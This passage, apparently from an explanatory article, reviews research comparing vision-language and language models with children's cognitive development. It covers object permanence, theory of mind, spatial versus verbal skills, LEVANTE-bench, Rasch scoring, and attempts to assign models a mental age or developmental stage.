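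This is good evidence that some high scores came from familiar answers. It is much weaker evidence about particular abilities, because the 45 pairs cover 12 abilities, an average of fewer than four pairs each. The overall comparison is also rough, since a model with a true accuracy of 70% on both versions could easily show a 10-point gap on 45 pairs by chance. The paper also plots the two accuracies separately, so a model that scored 70% on one version and 60% on the other could have got both right in anywhere from 30% to 60% of the pairs.

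Li and colleagues conclude that as models get larger, they use more shortcuts and their deficits persist, instead of their understanding improving. The results are more mixed, since they also report that a model's size did not straightforwardly predict how easily the reversed versions misled it.

### Spatial skills and verbal skills

The early abilities may look weak because the questions that test them are visually harder. To find the ball, a model has to follow one cup past several others. To choose a tool, it may only need to recognise the objects in a picture and recall from text what people do with them.

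*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives this objection some support. It tested models on 388 questions that need little language or general knowledge, such as tracing a line through a tangle or finding two identical shapes. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. The paper reported these scores in January 2026, and developers have since released successors to all three models. A model that switches lines at a crossing will probably also lose track of a cup in a shuffle, whether or not it knows that hidden objects still exist.

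The team also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 in each group. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently scored above that level, and it was still about 20 points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school population. The full test is also harder than its name suggests, because it includes paper folding and unfolded cubes, and adults got only 77.8% of the cube questions right.

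Chen and colleagues suspect that the models lose detail when they turn a picture into words. If that were the whole problem, models that can draw their answers should do much better. Three image generators took a version of the test in which they marked the answer on the picture. The best scored 18.3%, and none solved a maze. The two versions differ in their questions and scoring, but these results give no sign that drawing removes the difficulty.

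*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on written stories, so poor vision cannot explain their errors. The stories came from 46 kinds of task about other people's minds. The models dated from 2023 to 2025, and the best, including GPT-5.1, scored above 80% overall. Most scores for emotions, desires and figurative language were between 80% and 95%, but the median for questions about what someone else perceives was about 20%. Guessing would have given 25%, since each question had four options, so the models seem to have tended to choose a particular wrong answer. They may have reported what the reader knows instead of what the character can see.

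Tong and colleagues compared the results with the order of human milestones and cautiously suggest that Moravec's paradox applies here. Results within a single category give this some support. The models averaged about 95% on a task about several people's desires but only about 60% on a version of Repacholi and Gopnik's food experiment, which toddlers pass. Other results fit the human order. The models scored about 15 points lower on second-order false beliefs (what Anna wrongly thinks Ben believes) than on first-order ones (what Ben wrongly believes), and children also master the second-order ones later.

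These results fit a division between spatial and verbal skills better than one between early and late abilities. Working out what another person can see is a spatial problem even in a written story, and language models also had trouble with changes of viewpoint in written descriptions of homes. On CoreCognition, GPT-4o scored 10 points below people on mechanical reasoning, a late ability that often depends on imagining how parts move. It scored slightly above them (87.17% against 85.71%) on recognising where one object ends and another begins, an ability the benchmark assigns to infancy. Many spatial abilities develop early in children, so a model that is weak at them will appear to have developed in reverse order.

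### A comparison with 1,547 children

Most of these benchmarks take the children's order from earlier research or test only a few children. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada, who had given 309,108 answers. Its six tasks cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind, mental rotation and matrix reasoning (completing a grid of patterns). None tests object permanence or conservation.

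The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. All of them were close to chance on mental rotation, and even the commercial models, GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, did not score high on matrices. Larger models tended to match children more closely in which of the six tasks were harder, though not as closely as one group of children matched another.

Within a task, the agreement between children and models was weaker. Children found fractions and multiplication hard, whereas the models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. In mental rotation, children did better with flat shapes and models with solid ones. Models and children can therefore share the same order of difficulty across tasks but differ on which questions within a task are harder.

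The best evidence of a human-like progression comes from the models' errors. Tan and colleagues ran each model at least 10 times per question in English and compared the spread of its answers with that of children of similar ability. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, small models' errors resembled those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models' errors resembled those of more able children. This pattern did not appear in vocabulary or matrices. At least on some tasks, the differences between small and large models look a little like those between younger and older children.

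### Children are uneven too

Children do not move through the stages evenly. They conserve number years before they conserve volume, although the same reasoning should apply to both. Piaget called such a gap a horizontal *décalage*, French for a lag or shift. A model that conserves the number of coins but not the volume of clay could therefore still resemble a child. A model that reliably conserved volume but not number would be stranger, because it would reverse the order seen in children.

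An individual child can also be inconsistent. Robert Siegler, who had described children's answers on the balance scale with four rules, later proposed that development resembles overlapping waves, in which a child has several strategies at once and, with age, uses some more often and others less. In his 1995 study of number conservation, five-year-olds often explained one answer by the length of the row and another by what the experimenter had done to it.

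A child might judge by length in 60% of trials and by the experimenter's action in 40%. Asking whether the child "has" conservation hides this mixture, and so does labelling a model after one answer. Asking the same question many times, as Tan and colleagues did, would help, but the questions also need to separate the strategies. With rows of coins, a researcher could spread out one row, push another together, and add a coin to a third while making it shorter. A model that judges by length would then answer differently from one that judges by what was done to the coins.

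Overlapping waves also weaken the case for requiring a strict order. If a child uses mature reasoning on some hard tasks while still using immature reasoning on some easy ones, children will also show the combinations that a strict order rules out. A fair test would compare how often these combinations appear in children and in models, rather than treat a single reversal in a model as proof that it develops differently from children.

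### Watching one model learn

A more basic limitation of comparing finished models is that their scores don't show the order in which each model learned its abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model is not an earlier stage of a 72-billion-parameter one, and o1 is not simply GPT-4o after more of the same training. Two models could learn the abilities in opposite orders and finish with the same scores. A model may also have learned object permanence early, then got worse at questions about it after training that rewarded something else.

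Researchers can observe the order directly if developers release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. Tan and colleagues know of no prominent family of vision-language models whose developers have done this. They also had no access to text-producing vision-language models trained on data from children, which would have allowed a closer comparison.

Members of the same group had earlier used another benchmark, DevBench, to test OpenCLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. As training went on, its answers on language tasks grew more like those of adults. In *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024), Raj Sanjay Shah, Khushi Bhardwaj and Sashank Varma examined checkpoints from ten families of language models, using tests of number, language, concepts and abstract reasoning. The models agreed with people most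 during a certain period of training, so the most trained model is not always the best match for human development.

Neither study examined whether permanence comes before conservation. Comparing them would require equally demanding tests, because less demanding tests can reveal an ability earlier in training, as Hu and Frank found. If a researcher tested conservation with one still picture and permanence with a long video, conservation could appear first just because the picture was easier to process.

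### What a mental age could mean

The results of GPT-4 models on two benchmarks do not correspond to a single human age. In 2024, Xinglin Wang and colleagues released CogLM, a benchmark of 1,220 written questions based on Piaget's theory, and judged GPT-4's abilities comparable to those of a 20-year-old. But GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, scored only 48.94% on the permanence questions in CoreCognition.

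The way psychologists score tests helps explain why. For most of their tasks, Tan and colleagues used versions of the Rasch model, which gives each child an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. Leaving aside an adjustment for guessing, the chance of a right answer is:

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. One number can summarise the child's performance because the questions have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone. If a model is better at fractions than at counting, its ability score will wrongly predict which questions it gets right.

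Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, show how misleading a single score can be. They built ten browser-based tests modelled on a standard intelligence test for children and scored agents relative to children of a given age, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Against the norms for 16-year-olds, an agent running GPT-5.4 scored 103 overall, which is close to average. But its separate scores formed a profile that would be extraordinary in a teenager: 137 for verbal ability, 167 for working memory, 52 for visual and abstract reasoning, and 68 for processing speed.

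The exact scores are uncertain. The same agent's verbal score was 180 against the norms for seven-year-olds, which about one child in 20 million would reach if scores follow a normal curve. No test has been normed on enough children to support such a score. The low speed scores may also reflect trouble operating a browser. The contrast between verbal and visual scores is large enough to be credible despite these problems.

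Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an agent can behave like a child of a chosen age, which could be useful in tutoring. Telling the agent an age did not work: GPT-5.4 got 53% of the available marks when told to act like a seven-year-old and 52% when told to act like a 16-year-old. The team then added limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning, based partly on recordings of children. With these limits, the score rose with the age setting, from 41% for the youngest to 50% for the oldest.

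One of those limits makes the younger simulated children easier to mislead by height and area, as young children are in Piaget's liquid task. If such an agent failed this task, the failure would come from its designers' instructions and would not be evidence that the underlying model had passed through a preoperational stage.

A mental age makes more sense for a single narrow task. For example, a researcher could find the age group whose scores and errors on simple arithmetic are most like a model's, and report that age for arithmetic alone. The match would only be in the answers, and the model might produce them in a different way from people of that age.

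Some tests assign a model to a stage based on the style of its writing. *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026) uses the psychologist Robert Kegan's theory of how people make sense of their experience. At stage 2 of this theory, people organise their thinking around their own needs, at stage 3 around relationships and others' expectations, and at stage 4 around values they have worked out for themselves. At stage 5, they can weigh several systems of values against each other. The researchers had 29 language models complete 20 sentences, such as "When a promise is broken...", and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the answers. Its ratings placed GPT-3.5 Turbo at stage 2 and most current leading models between stage 4 and the transition to stage 5.

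No human checked these ratings. When the team gave the same sentences to 83 people, three trained raters agreed only moderately on which stages to assign, and language models' ratings exactly matched the human ratings in 46.3% of cases. Xiao and colleagues state that their labels apply only to the text produced, and they do not claim that a model has a developmental stage.

That limit matters because the stage of a particular answer depends on the prompt as well as on the model. In another experiment, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of people at stages 2 to 5 and had it complete the sentences as each person would. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2, models from two other companies, identified the intended stage of its answers every time.
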